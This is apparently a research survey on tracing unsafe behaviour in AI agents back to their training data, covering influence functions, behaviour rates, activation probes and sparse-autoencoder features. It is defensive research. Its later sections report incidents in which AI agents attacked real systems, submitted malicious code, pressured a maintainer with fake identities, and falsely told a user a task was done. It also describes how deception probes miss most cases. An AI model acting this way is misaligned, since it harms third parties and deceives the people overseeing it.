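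These numbers may not carry over to an agent that rarely does the unsafe thing. A hundred runs of an agent that fails 1% of the time yield about one failure. The coding of outcomes also matters. Agia and colleagues use 1 and −1 so that every run contributes, and warn that ignoring failures may require more runs. This coding gives the same ranking as subtracting one half from a verdict of 0 or 1. It works well when successes and failures are about equally common. But in the deletion example, where 10.8% of episodes fail, it would multiply the variance of C's score by 2.3 compared with using 0 and 1.

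Another difference is that the robots' policies have no convenient log-probability. They are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps to produce an action. Agia and colleagues tried using the denoising training loss instead, which is related to a bound on the log-likelihood, but the demonstrated actions that scored highest rarely resembled the actions they were supposed to explain.

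They replaced it with the squared size of the noise that the network predicts, on both sides of the influence formula. This quantity has no obvious connection to how likely an action is, but they cite earlier work in which it predicted the effect of leaving out training examples better than the loss did. It also takes less compute. Language models give exact log-probabilities for their tokens, so an investigator studying a language-model agent does not need this step.

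The substitute may explain why the method worked on TuckBox. If a policy fails in every episode, averaging over its failures is the same as averaging over all its episodes, so the exact log-likelihood gradients average to zero. The substitute's gradients need not cancel. CUPID probably ranked the demonstrations by how much they resembled the failed sliding motion, which happened to be the right thing to remove. With exact log-probabilities, an agent that *always* deletes the file would give the investigator only noise, which is the saturation problem again, but for the whole behaviour.

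### TUCO: keeping the episodes apart

CUPID gives each demonstration one total, and two demonstrations can have the same total for different reasons. *TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the scores for individual runs in a table with a row for each run and a column for each demonstration. Multiplying each score in a column by that run's return and adding up the results gives CUPID's total. The column also shows which runs the demonstration made more or less likely, which the total leaves out. TUCO picks demonstrations that have a high total and support runs that the demonstrations chosen so far do not.

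The same table would help with an agent's failures. In the deletion example, A scores 0.81 on failing episodes with a skipped check and −0.09 on those with a completed check, while D scores 0 and 0.96. A and D therefore explain different failures, and removing data like A would leave the failures D explains untouched. By their averages alone, 0.66 and 0.16, A would simply seem to matter about four times as much. However, keeping the scores separate requires the investigator to store a gradient for every episode instead of merging them into one.

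Zhu and colleagues tested TUCO on choosing simulated demonstrations to train a real robot arm. For each of three tasks, they had 10 recorded successes on the real robot and picked 600 of 1,200 simulated demonstrations. Over 40 trials per task, the average success rate was 85.8% with TUCO, 73.3% with CUPID, and 25.8% with either a random selection or all 1,200. In their simulated transfer tests, TUCO's advantage over ranking by total alone was much smaller, averaging 2.1 percentage points.

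Using only successful runs can be valid, because the identity for failing episodes also works for successes. Averaging log-likelihood gradients over successes sampled from a policy gives the gradient of its log success rate. The conditions for this did not fully hold in the real-robot test, partly because the policy that produced the recordings had been trained only on simulated data. Zhu and colleagues therefore interpret the scores only as support for the successful behaviour they had observed.

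### When the agent generates its own training data

Imitation learning starts from a fixed set of demonstrations, but in reinforcement learning the agent produces its own training data, which changes what an influence score means.

Hu and colleagues studied agents trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that alternates between collecting experience and updating the policy. They compared the effects of individual records under three targets.

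| Target | Definition | What it brought out |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Log-probability of one action in one state | How a habit forms during training |
| Return | Average of each action's log-probability times its advantage | Records that hold learning back |
| Sequence | Average log-likelihood of a whole reply times the advantage at its last token | Replies that help or hinder detoxifying a language model |

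With the action target, the most influential records changed during training. While the simulated car was learning to slow down, they were at first records in which slowing down had gone well or another action had gone badly, regardless of the traffic. Later they were mostly records of similar situations, which suggests that the agent had begun to connect the action with its context.

Hu and colleagues used the return target as a proxy for the expected return, which they considered too noisy to use directly. Its states and actions come from the policy at the start of each round, so they could reuse the training records instead of running extra episodes. In a grid world, the most harmful records included moves away from the goal that had been credited as good. Removing records with negative scores and repeating the round usually improved the agent, while removing the same number at random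 usually made it worse.

The comparison between the return and sequence targets is the most relevant to language models. Hu and colleagues trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model to write less toxic 30-token continuations. A toxicity classifier rewarded the finished text, and a penalty on each token discouraged the model from drifting too far from its original version. In every round, they removed records that scored negative under one of the two targets. With the return target, the model learned faster than with ordinary PPO at first, but soon levelled off and ended no better, while with the sequence target it did clearly better than with either of the other methods.

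Hu and colleagues conclude that the sequence target suits this setting better because it emphasises the classifier's output for the whole text. The return target weights every token by its own advantage, which also includes the drift penalty. An investigator who reuses the reward from an agent's training could have the same problem, because that reward may include terms for brevity or speed that are unrelated to the unsafe act.

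None of these scores measures what would have happened if a record had never existed. Suppose that early in training an agent skips a check, deletes a file and earns a reward. The update makes the agent skip the check more often in the next round and earn more such rewards. Without the first episode, some of the later ones would not have happened. An ordinary influence score holds the later data fixed and misses this effect, and Hu and colleagues warn that the error may grow exponentially over many rounds. They therefore limit each analysis to a single round, and acknowledge that their scores still lack a clear counterfactual meaning.

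*D'BEAST* (2026), a study of driving agents, handles the problem by replaying a fixed log of training experience exactly, with a single update or only its penalty removed, to see how the final policy changes. The effect is well defined, but it applies only to an agent whose later experiences would stay the same after the removal.

### Language-model agents

No published study appears to have used a behaviour rate to trace an unsafe act by a language-model agent to its training data. Hu and colleagues' toxicity experiment used a similar method, but each episode was one short reply with no tools.

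*Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) uses the expected return as its target for language models that learn from automatically checked answers. It estimates how much each training prompt contributes to the return on held-out prompts, reusing earlier responses to avoid generating new ones for every estimate. Because the aim is to make training more efficient, the return measures success at the task rather than a particular behaviour.

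Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, also score whole episodes during reinforcement learning. Their target is the average log-likelihood of a fixed set of answers that people preferred. They discard episodes with negative scores and give more weight to those with higher scores. This method beat ordinary PPO in most comparisons on maths, physics and everyday reasoning. This target needs no sampled test episodes, but it measures how well the model reproduces particular answers. Because the model did not write those answers, their formatting and style affect the measurement, whereas these effects would cancel in a behaviour rate.

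Nautiyal's results on single replies favour targets built from the model's own text, but the rankings changed when new responses were generated. Anyone who tries a behaviour rate as the target for an agent should therefore repeat the analysis with a second sample of episodes.

### Rare acts and expensive environments

The number of episodes needed is inversely proportional to the behaviour rate. Collecting 59 failures takes about 550 episodes if the agent fails 10.8% of the time, 5,900 if it fails 1% of the time, and 59,000 if it fails once in a thousand episodes. Short replies are quick to sample. In Hu and colleagues' toxicity experiment, generating and scoring a round of 256 replies took under two seconds, while the ordinary update took 86 seconds. An agent that browses websites or compiles software can need many minutes for one episode, as well as a sandbox where its mistakes do no harm.

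Developers often run such episodes anyway to measure an agent's safety, and they can reuse them if they kept the full text and the exact model version. Agia and colleagues suggest using a smaller model to choose data for a larger one, after finding that demonstrations selected for small robot policies also improved a large general-purpose policy. A developer would have to check whether an unsafe habit of a language-model agent has the same causes in a smaller model.

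For a rare act, the investigator can start from a recorded history shortly before it happened and sample only what comes next. In the deletion example, starting after the skipped check raises the failure rate from 10.8% to 90%. However, the skip is then part of the fixed history, so example A scores zero. Sampling has to start before any decision the investigator wants to explain.

Another possibility is to make the act more common, for example by sampling from an earlier checkpoint that fails more often, and then correct for the difference. If $q$ is the distribution that produced the episodes, then

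$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim q}\left[\frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\,V(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right].$$

The environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio, which leaves a product of one factor per token. This product varies widely between long episodes. If the log of each factor varies independently with a standard deviation of just 0.05, then over 2,000 tokens the log of the product has a standard deviation of 2.2. An episode one standard deviation above the average would count about 90 times as much as an episode one standard deviation below, so a few episodes would determine the ranking.

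### Transcripts from another model

Sometimes the only failing episodes available come from an older version of the agent or from a different model. Averaging over them without a correction introduces an error that more data cannot remove.

Suppose the transcripts come from an agent that makes the same decisions about checks and deletions but gets 95% of its formatting tokens right. Each formatting token then contributes $0.95 - 0.8 = 0.15$ on average instead of zero. As the investigator collects more transcripts, example C's score converges to 3.0, far above A's 0.66.

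If harmless transcripts from the same source are available, subtracting their average gradient removes much of this error. The other agent formats its text equally well whether or not it deletes the file, so C's score returns to zero, while A's becomes 0.74. The subtraction removes only what the two groups have in common, so if the failing transcripts come from longer or harder tasks, some of the difference in style will still affect the ranking.

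## Scores from judges, classifiers and internal probes

Estimating a behaviour rate can take thousands of episodes when the unsafe act is rare. An investigator with a single log would rather score that log for the behaviour and differentiate the score. Whether this works depends on the kind of score. "Classifier score" can mean a judge's verdict on finished text, the output of a classifier attached to the model, or the reading of a probe inside the model.

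### Three kinds of score

A judge has access only to finished text. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge deception in simulated everyday tasks such as email and shopping. In one task, the agent had to forward an email with a return label but could not read the attachment. It created a text file, gave it the original filename, sent it, and told the user that it had forwarded the printable label. This run scored higher on task completion than one in which the agent admitted the problem. To find such cases, the judge compares the agent's claims with its recorded tool outputs.

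Like the behaviour rate, a judge's verdict can serve as a target only through sampling. This is true even when the judge is a neural network, because gradients cannot flow through the text passed between the agent and the judge.

A differentiable classifier takes the agent's output probabilities or activations directly as input, without converting them to text, so backpropagation can run through the classifier, whose weights stay fixed, into the agent. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) used a simple score of this kind in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They showed Llama-3.1-8B a dialogue, asked whether the assistant in it was deceptive, and subtracted the probability of "NO" from the probability of "YES".

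This yes-or-no score measures how the model judges a dialogue, which can differ from how the model behaves. Bajwa and Poesio also *steered* the model by adding a direction to its activations while it ran. One setting for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false beliefs, raised a judge's rating of the model's replies from about 1 to above 9 out of 10, while the yes-or-no score moved the opposite way. That setting was extreme, and it made the replies much less coherent. In most other settings, the yes-or-no score moved but the judged behaviour hardly changed. An investigator who targeted this score might therefore find the data that taught the model to recognise deception rather than the data that taught it to deceive.

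A probe is a linear classifier on the activations of one layer. Its score is $\mathbf v^\top a_\ell(x,\theta)$, where $a_\ell(x,\theta)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ on text $x$ and $\mathbf v$ is a fixed direction. One way to find $\mathbf v$ is to average the activations over examples that show the behaviour and subtract the average over examples that do not. If the examples come in matched pairs, the subtraction cancels whatever the two examples in each pair share. Another way is to fit a logistic regression and use its weights.

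### From a probe to a ranking

Kowal and colleagues use the probe's score as the target of the ordinary influence formula. Let $J_x$ be the matrix of derivatives of $a_\ell(x,\theta)$ with respect to the parameters. The target's gradient is then $J_x^\top \mathbf v$, and the score of a training example $z$ is

$$\mathcal I_{\mathbf v}(z) = -\,(J_x^\top \mathbf v)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta).$$

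This method, *Concept Influence*, leaves the training side of the formula unchanged, so it takes as much computing as a standard influence function. Three further approximations make it much faster.

The first drops the curvature by replacing $H$ with the identity matrix. Parameters after layer $\ell$ cannot affect the probe, so they drop out. Earlier parameters affect the training loss only through the activations at layer $\ell$. If $g_z$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to those activations, the chain rule gives

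$$\mathcal I_{\mathbf v}(z) \approx -\,\mathbf v^\top J_x J_z^\top g_z.$$

The matrix $J_x J_z^\top$ describes how much a training step that changes the activations on $z$ also changes them on $x$. The second approximation replaces this matrix with the identity too, which leaves $-\mathbf v^\top g_z$. The logged text $x$ no longer appears in the formula, so every episode gives the same ranking, and only the choice of probe still connects that ranking to the unsafe act.

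The third approximation replaces $-g_z$, the direction in which the activations would have to move to lower the loss. Write $p$ for the training prompt, $y$ for the training response and $y'$ for the response the model would give before training. Since training makes the model respond more like $y$ and less like $y'$, one can use the difference between the activations on the two:

$$\text{projection difference} = \mathbf v^\top\bigl[a_\ell(p,y) - a_\ell(p,y')\bigr].$$

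This step is a heuristic because the two directions may not match. The paper's equations also drop the minus sign. With the sign restored, a positive score means that training on the example should strengthen the concept.

The *vector filter* leaves out the model's own response, so its score is $\mathbf v^\top a_\ell(p,y)$. Suppose a probe for destructive actions reads 5.0 on a training episode that clears a temporary folder and 4.8 on the model's own response. On another episode, which deletes a file without checking, it reads 2.0, and −1.0 on the model's own response. The vector filter ranks the first episode higher, although the model has almost nothing to learn from it. Projection difference scores the two episodes 0.2 and 3.0.

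Kowal and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 training examples:

| Method | Needs for each training example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard influence function | Parameter gradient | 1,161 s |
| Concept Influence | Parameter gradient | 1,170 s |
| Projection difference | Activations on two responses, one newly generated | 142 s |
| Vector filter | Activations on one response | 57 s |

The times for the first two methods leave out estimating the inverse Hessian, which adds considerably to both.

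### Filtering data by concept

To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets. Half of each dataset was ordinary, and the other half contained extreme political opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, or wrong solutions to school maths problems, depending on the dataset. A judge rated the resulting models from 0 to 100 for two traits, "evil" and sycophancy. For the two gradient methods, they sampled responses from the fine-tuned model, picked the five that showed the trait most strongly and averaged their gradients. They then removed the highest- or lowest-ranked training examples and trained again.

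For Qwen and the evil trait, filtering with Concept Influence worked better than filtering with standard influence functions on all four datasets. A small part of the data caused much of the harm. Qwen's evil score was about 1 after training on the whole insecure-code dataset, and about 10 after training on only the highest-ranked examples.

The two faster methods did well on the opinions and the medical advice. On the maths mistakes, the vector filter sometimes completely failed to find the harmful examples, and projection difference was less reliable than influence functions. This is probably because a wrong sum does not sound evil, so the activations it produces barely point along the evil direction, even if training on many wrong sums changes the model's character. An agent's unsafe habit could also come from data that looks just as innocent, such as clean-up jobs in which deleting files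 was the right thing to do.

No method was best in every case. Projection difference did best for sycophancy in Qwen on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest this is because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, so it helped to subtract what it would have said anyway. On Llama, all the methods that used a vector did better than standard influence functions. Training on insecure code did not make Llama misaligned, so that dataset could not be used to test the rankings on Llama.

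Concept Influence and standard influence functions used the same responses and the same curvature estimate, so comparing them shows how much the target matters. Their scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the datasets, with medical advice the exception. The three methods that shared a vector mostly agreed with one another better than the two faster ones among them agreed with influence functions.

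Kowal and colleagues also filtered OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Training Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the model's score for handling conversations from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same conversation score and an evil score of 0.8. The vector filter, which was the fastest method, gave the best result on this ordinary data, though the harm from training on all of it was small.

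### Tracing a behaviour nobody planted

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied a fault in OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published its training data. After supervised fine-tuning, the developers trained the model on 378,341 preference pairs, each with a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected one. Before this stage, the 7-billion-parameter model refused harmful requests. Afterwards, it complied with 7.6% of harmful requests that included a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

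They collected 150 prompts that triggered the fault. For each prompt, they ran a harmful reply and a refusal through the model from before preference training, then subtracted the refusal's average activations from the harmful reply's. The probe was the mean of these 150 differences. They computed the same kind of difference for each preference pair, accepted response minus rejected response, and ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between that difference and the probe. The method resembles projection difference, but uses the rejected response in place of the model's own.

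Steering the earlier model by adding the probe to its activations raised harmful replies from 0% to 29% on requests with a formatting instruction, but had little effect on the same requests without one. The probe had therefore captured this particular fault rather than harmfulness in general.

The researchers then removed the top-ranked pairs, or switched their accepted and rejected responses, and repeated the preference training. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies, which was 7.6% with the original data.

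| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Gradient similarity (LESS) | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Probe | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| Toxicity judge | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 3.7 |

The probe gave the best results with 30,000 pairs. Removing them cut the behaviour by 63%, and switching them cut it by 78%. When the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs, both other methods worked better than the probe. Removing 12,000 pairs chosen by LESS worked nearly as well as removing 30,000 chosen by the probe. Switching 12,000 pairs chosen by the probe worked worse than switching 12,000 random pairs. Switching 30,000 random pairs cut the behaviour by 35%, so part of the 78% reduction is not due to the ranking. The results for random removal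 range from 6.7% to 8.2%, so differences of about a percentage point between single training runs may be noise.

Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge. These figures exclude the cost of finding the 150 prompts, which LESS also needed. The search started from 8,000 candidates and sampled 100 responses to each from both versions of the model, with and without a formatting instruction.

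Xiao and Aranguri also scored each pair by its highest cosine with any of the 150 differences. Removing 30,000 pairs by this score left 4.5% of replies harmful, a worse result than with the average. The score was better at identifying bad sources. Twenty language models had written the responses, and removing every pair that involved the four models this score ranked as most suspect cut harmful replies to 1.2%, compared with 2.3% for the four chosen using the average. Each ranking method picked a different set of four models, but removing any of these sets cut harmful replies by more than half.

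### Representation gradient tracing

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines activations with gradients. Its method, representation gradient tracing (RepT), joins two vectors to describe a text. The first is the activation at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the context. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the response, which indicates how the model's state would have to change to begin that response. A training example's score is the cosine similarity between its joined vector and that of an unsafe output.

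The researchers hid 250 harmful examples among 4,750 ordinary ones and fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At least 98% of the 100 examples RepT ranked highest were harmful, compared with 43–56% for LESS. In a second test, 5% of the examples contained a trigger word that changed the tone of the response. RepT found these almost perfectly, while LESS did little better than chance. RepT can also score single tokens. After a model had wrongly learned that the symbol for silver is "Na", RepT gave "Na" the highest score of any token in the training text.

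These figures show that RepT can find planted examples, which is easier than showing that those examples caused the output. The examples with the trigger all had the same word in the prompt, and the activation at the end of the prompt could easily reflect that word. Li and colleagues did not test for causation by retraining the model without the top-ranked data. For an agent, RepT could use the activation just before the unsafe tool call and the gradient at the call's first token. This would suit a deletion made in a single call, but not a leak spread over forty calls that each look harmless.

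### Reading a probe over a long episode

An episode contains text from the user and the tools as well as the agent, so a probe for hacking will respond if a tool returns a web page about hacking. Zhang and colleagues therefore apply their probes only to text the agent wrote. The investigator must also choose when in the episode to apply a probe. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), one probe uses the activations just before each tool call to predict whether the call will be low, medium or high risk. The probes in *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) cover nine positions, from before the model starts reasoning to the token where it decides whether to use a tool.

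A probe reading taken before the agent's reasoning reflects how the request and the history have inclined the agent to act. By the end of the tool call, the text already contains `delete_file`, and the probe may be responding only to that word. The history is fixed in both cases, so training data that led the agent into that history gets no credit. The log-probability of selected tokens has the same limitation.

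If the target covers many tokens, the probe's readings for them have to be combined into one number. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes several ways to do this, including taking the mean, the maximum, the last token's reading, or the highest average over any short window.

Each rule gives a different gradient, so the choice of rule can change the ranking. Suppose the agent wrote 2,000 tokens, and the five neighbouring tokens that contain the act have the highest readings. Extra weight on training example T raises the reading by 0.2 on each of those five tokens and doesn't change the others. Extra weight on example U, which is unrelated to the act, raises the reading by 0.01 on every token.

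| Rule | T: taught the act | U: unrelated | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 0.0005 | 0.01 | U |
| Maximum | 0.2 | 0.01 | T |
| Last token of the episode | 0 | 0.01 | U |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 0.1 | 0.01 | T |

Averaging a probe's score over every token in an episode dilutes the signal from the unsafe act, as does using the likelihood of the whole episode. Using only the score at the last token misses the act unless the episode ends with it.

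The best rule for detecting a behaviour depends on where in the text the evidence lies. Bajwa and Poesio compared rules by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random example of the behaviour above a random counterexample, where guessing gives 0.5. Their sycophantic and honest replies differed mainly in the final word. On new data of this kind, the best probe used the last token and scored 0.88, while the probes that used the mean over tokens did worst. Whether a conversation has high stakes depends on the whole conversation. The best probe for detecting this used the mean and scored 0.77, compared with 0.69 for the last token.

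Some probes learn how much weight to give each token, commonly with a softmax, which makes each weight proportional to the exponential of a learned score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that such probes raise too many false alarms on long texts and replaces the softmax with a maximum. A long text can also hide an act, because if one token has a score of 5 and the other 1,999 have a score of 0, the first gets only 7% of the weight. Averaging over a short window is a compromise that still reduces some noise. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) used a window of 16 tokens.

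When a run has many steps, it makes sense to pool the readings twice, first within each step and then across steps. Taking the mean within each step stops a long passage of reasoning from outweighing a short tool call. Across steps, the investigator can take the maximum for a single act, such as a deletion, or the mean for a gradual leak. The maximum is fragile when two steps have similar readings. If the reading is 3.0 at step 4 and 3.1 at step 14, the whole gradient comes from step 14, although a slightly different model might have put step 4 first. In that case, it is safer to rank the training data separately for each of the two steps.

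### Does a chat probe work on tool calls?

Probes often do worse on text unlike their training data. The best high-stakes probe that Bajwa and Poesio tested on new data had an AUROC of 0.99 on single user messages similar to its training data, and 0.77 on real conversations with several turns. Most of their deception probes scored above 0.95 on new examples that kept the training format, in which only the system prompt made an answer deceptive. None scored above 0.71 on examples where the answers themselves differed. Tool calls differ from the probes' training data more than either the real conversations or these last examples do.

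Training probes on agent episodes seems to help. Zhang and colleagues trained probes mainly on episodes that their judge had labelled, and the probe for outright false claims reached an AUROC of 0.98. But when they set the threshold to flag 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 19% of the 37 deceptive episodes. That is a serious weakness in a monitor, but it matters less for attribution, which doesn't use a threshold.

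More importantly, the study's episodes came from other companies' models, and the researchers replayed them through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, to get activations. An investigator tracing training data needs to probe the agent's own activations, because the data can affect the probe's reading only by changing that agent's parameters.

A probe that detects a behaviour well can still be a poor target for tracing that behaviour to training data. Bajwa and Poesio found that, for deception and high stakes, logistic regression gave the best detector on new data, but the difference of means had more effect when they used it to steer the model. A direction can detect a behaviour by picking up something that accompanies it, and training data that strengthens such a direction may not make the behaviour more common. It is therefore worth testing a probe by steering, as Xiao and Aranguri did, before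 using it to rank training data.

### Data that moves the score but not the behaviour

Even a probe that passes the steering test can lead to the wrong data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origins of emergent misalignment in four open models. They used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that split activations into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. They selected features that grew stronger when a model became misaligned, such as one that responds to requests for an "evil" assistant. Steering with that feature alone made a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice.

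The researchers then ranked a million web documents by each feature's mean activation, which amounts to a vector filter. They chose the mean over the maximum so that one word with a high activation could not put a document at the top of the ranking. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. Fine-tuning a model on a feature's top 1,000 documents strengthened that feature in 21 of 23 cases.

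For three of the features, Vetter and colleagues turned highly ranked documents into questions and answers that kept the human author's content and tone. Fine-tuning on these pairs produced little misaligned behaviour. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a run where 32% of the answers were incoherent. Unedited documents did even worse. But when a language model wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, the misaligned rate in the larger Gemma model reached 10.4%, with under 10% of answers incoherent. New pairs based on random documents gave a misaligned rate of 4.0%.

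Both the topic and the form of the text therefore mattered, and the feature's mean activation had not distinguished the two. The documents may still have helped to create the features during pretraining, but Vetter and colleagues lacked the computing budget to test this by adding or removing such documents. They also had to search a public corpus, because the models' real pretraining data is secret.

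A score can also miss data that causes the behaviour. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic tool-use episodes raised the rate at which it leaked information in a test scenario from 4.6% to about 24%. Filtering out the harmful actions left the rate at about 24%, and episodes written to be benign from the start raised it to 15.5%. A vector filter for harmful content would probably have missed most of this benign data, though the study did not use probes.

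Concept Influence is less prone to this error because a training example doesn't have to display the concept to score highly. It can still give high scores to safe data on the same topic. For example, text explaining why agents should not delete files without permission may well strengthen a model's representation of unauthorised deletion, and so rank near the top.

The OLMo 2 ranking contains milder cases. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, an online account of Xiao and Aranguri's study, describes the five pairs at the top of the list. One prompt asks for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and another for a crude comic trading card of a football player. In all five, the accepted response complies and the rejected one refuses. Many people would not call a mocking poem unsafe, and a developer who removed everything like it might end up with a model that refuses too much.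 After the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, the model refused 9.2% of harmless requests, up from 6.8%, but removing random pairs had almost the same effect.

The same pairs also illustrate the best argument for using concepts. They have little wording in common with a request to spread false information about a competitor in 50 words, so a text search for similar requests would have missed them. But both the pairs and the fault involve a preference for complying over refusing, and changing the top-ranked pairs reduced the fault.

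Kowal and colleagues, who turned to concepts partly for this reason, give another example. They asked a misaligned model how to get revenge, and it recommended a black-market weapon and mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. They then used a sparse autoencoder to group the training data by subject. Standard influence functions ranked legal terms, tax relief and food highest, while Concept Influence ranked slavery, conspiracy theories and crime highest. This is only one prompt, but removing whole groups of data also changed the evil trait more when Concept Influence had chosen the groups.

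How well a probe captures a concept rather than surface wording depends on the examples used to build it. For an unauthorised deletion, an investigator could build pairs of episodes that share the same file and tool call but differ in whether the user gives permission. Taking activations only on the tool call, and subtracting one episode's from the other's, would cancel most of what the model represents about deletion itself and leave mainly the effect of permission.

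## Choosing the prompts to average over

A single log may not show how an agent usually behaves. Anthropic (2026) studied an incident in which one of its internal research models broke into other organisations' systems during a cybersecurity test, worked out that they were real, and stopped. When the company re-ran the model from partway through the transcript, the model kept attacking in most of the runs. An investigator with only the original log would therefore be trying to explain why the model stopped, which is not what it usually did from that point.

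The investigator targets a tendency by choosing a *prompt set*, computing a target on each prompt and averaging the results. A prompt can be a new task or the history of a logged episode, cut off before the act. Each target can be a contrast, a behaviour rate or a probe reading.

### What averaging does to the scores

Let $f_k$ be the target on prompt $k$ and $w_k$ the prompt's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The combined target is $F = \sum_k w_k f_k$. Because gradients add,

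$$\nabla_\theta F = \sum_k w_k \nabla_\theta f_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathcal I_F(z) = \sum_k w_k\,\mathcal I_{f_k}(z).$$

The average gradient therefore gives exactly the average influence score, but the result no longer shows how the scores varied from prompt to prompt.

Suppose an agent destroys files without permission on ten prompts. Five ask it to clean up a disk and five ask it to move files to a new server. These are made-up scores for four training examples:

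| What the training example taught | Each clean-up prompt | Each move prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: delete old files to free space | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Q: overwrite files at the destination | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| R: write valid file commands | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| S: delete duplicates, but keep copies when moving | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

R has the highest average, although it does not have the largest effect on any prompt. P and Q cause different failures, but the average puts them side by side in the middle of the list. S has as large an effect as either of them on every prompt, but its effects cancel in the average, so it looks irrelevant. With five kinds of task instead of two, P and Q would each average only 0.2.

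If $J_k$ is the behaviour rate on prompt $k$, the average log-likelihood gradient over failing episodes on that prompt is $\nabla_\theta \log J_k$. Averaging these gradients over prompts therefore gives the gradient of the average *log* rate. If the agent fails on one prompt half the time and on another 1% of the time, the rarer failure's weight relative to the other is 50 times what it would be in the average rate. Multiplying each prompt's gradient by $J_k$ before averaging gives the gradient of the average rate instead.

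### When one prompt outweighs the rest

A long episode or an unlikely action can produce a gradient many times larger than those of the other prompts. Suppose nine prompts have the gradient $(1, 0)$ and a tenth has $(0, 20)$. Training example E pushes the parameters in the direction $(1, 0)$ and training example F in the direction $(0, 1)$, so E affects nine prompts and F affects one.

| How the gradients are averaged | Average gradient | Score of E | Score of F |
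|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | (0.9, 2.0) | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Each gradient scaled to length 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Lengths above 2 cut to 2 | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.9 | 0.2 |

With the plain mean, the tenth prompt determines the ranking. Scaling every gradient to the same length gives each prompt equal weight, but it also amplifies gradients that carry almost no information. If an action is so close to certain that its gradient has length 0.01 and is mostly rounding error, scaling it to length 1 multiplies that error by 100. Capping the length avoids this because it doesn't change small gradients.

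Whether to normalise the gradients depends on the target. For a log-likelihood, the size of the gradient mostly reflects the text's length and how surprising it is, which has little to do with how much the prompt matters. For a behaviour rate, a large gradient means training can easily change how often the agent misbehaves on that prompt. Normalising removes this information, so the scores no longer estimate the change in the average rate.

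The inverse Hessian can also undo the normalisation, because two gradients of length 1 can produce scores of very different sizes if the training loss is much flatter along one than along the other. An investigator who has kept a separate list of scores for each prompt can instead divide each list by its standard deviation across the training examples and then average the lists. This puts the prompts on the same scale because the division happens after the inverse Hessian has been applied.

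### Replaying an incident

The narrowest prompt set consists of replays of one incident. A well-documented case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026, AISI was running a cyber evaluation with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

One of the models was Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, whose task was to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that after its first attempts failed, the agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The attack did not succeed.

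AISI followed this up in October with *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) describes the method. The researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether the attack would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, but the attack rate did not fall. When asked, the model agreed that the attack would cause harm, but it went ahead anyway.

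The attack rate depended heavily on the model. Kumari reports that when Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

Edits to the transcript did matter in some other incidents Anthropic studied. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It went ahead much less often after the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In another, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Making it clearer that the environment was real hardly changed what the model did, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop.

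A replay point with an attack rate of 83% would suit a behaviour-rate target, since a hundred replays would give about 83 attacks and 17 runs without one for comparison. Explaining why the agent switched from the simulated network to the real project would require replays that start before the switch.

### Changing one feature at a time

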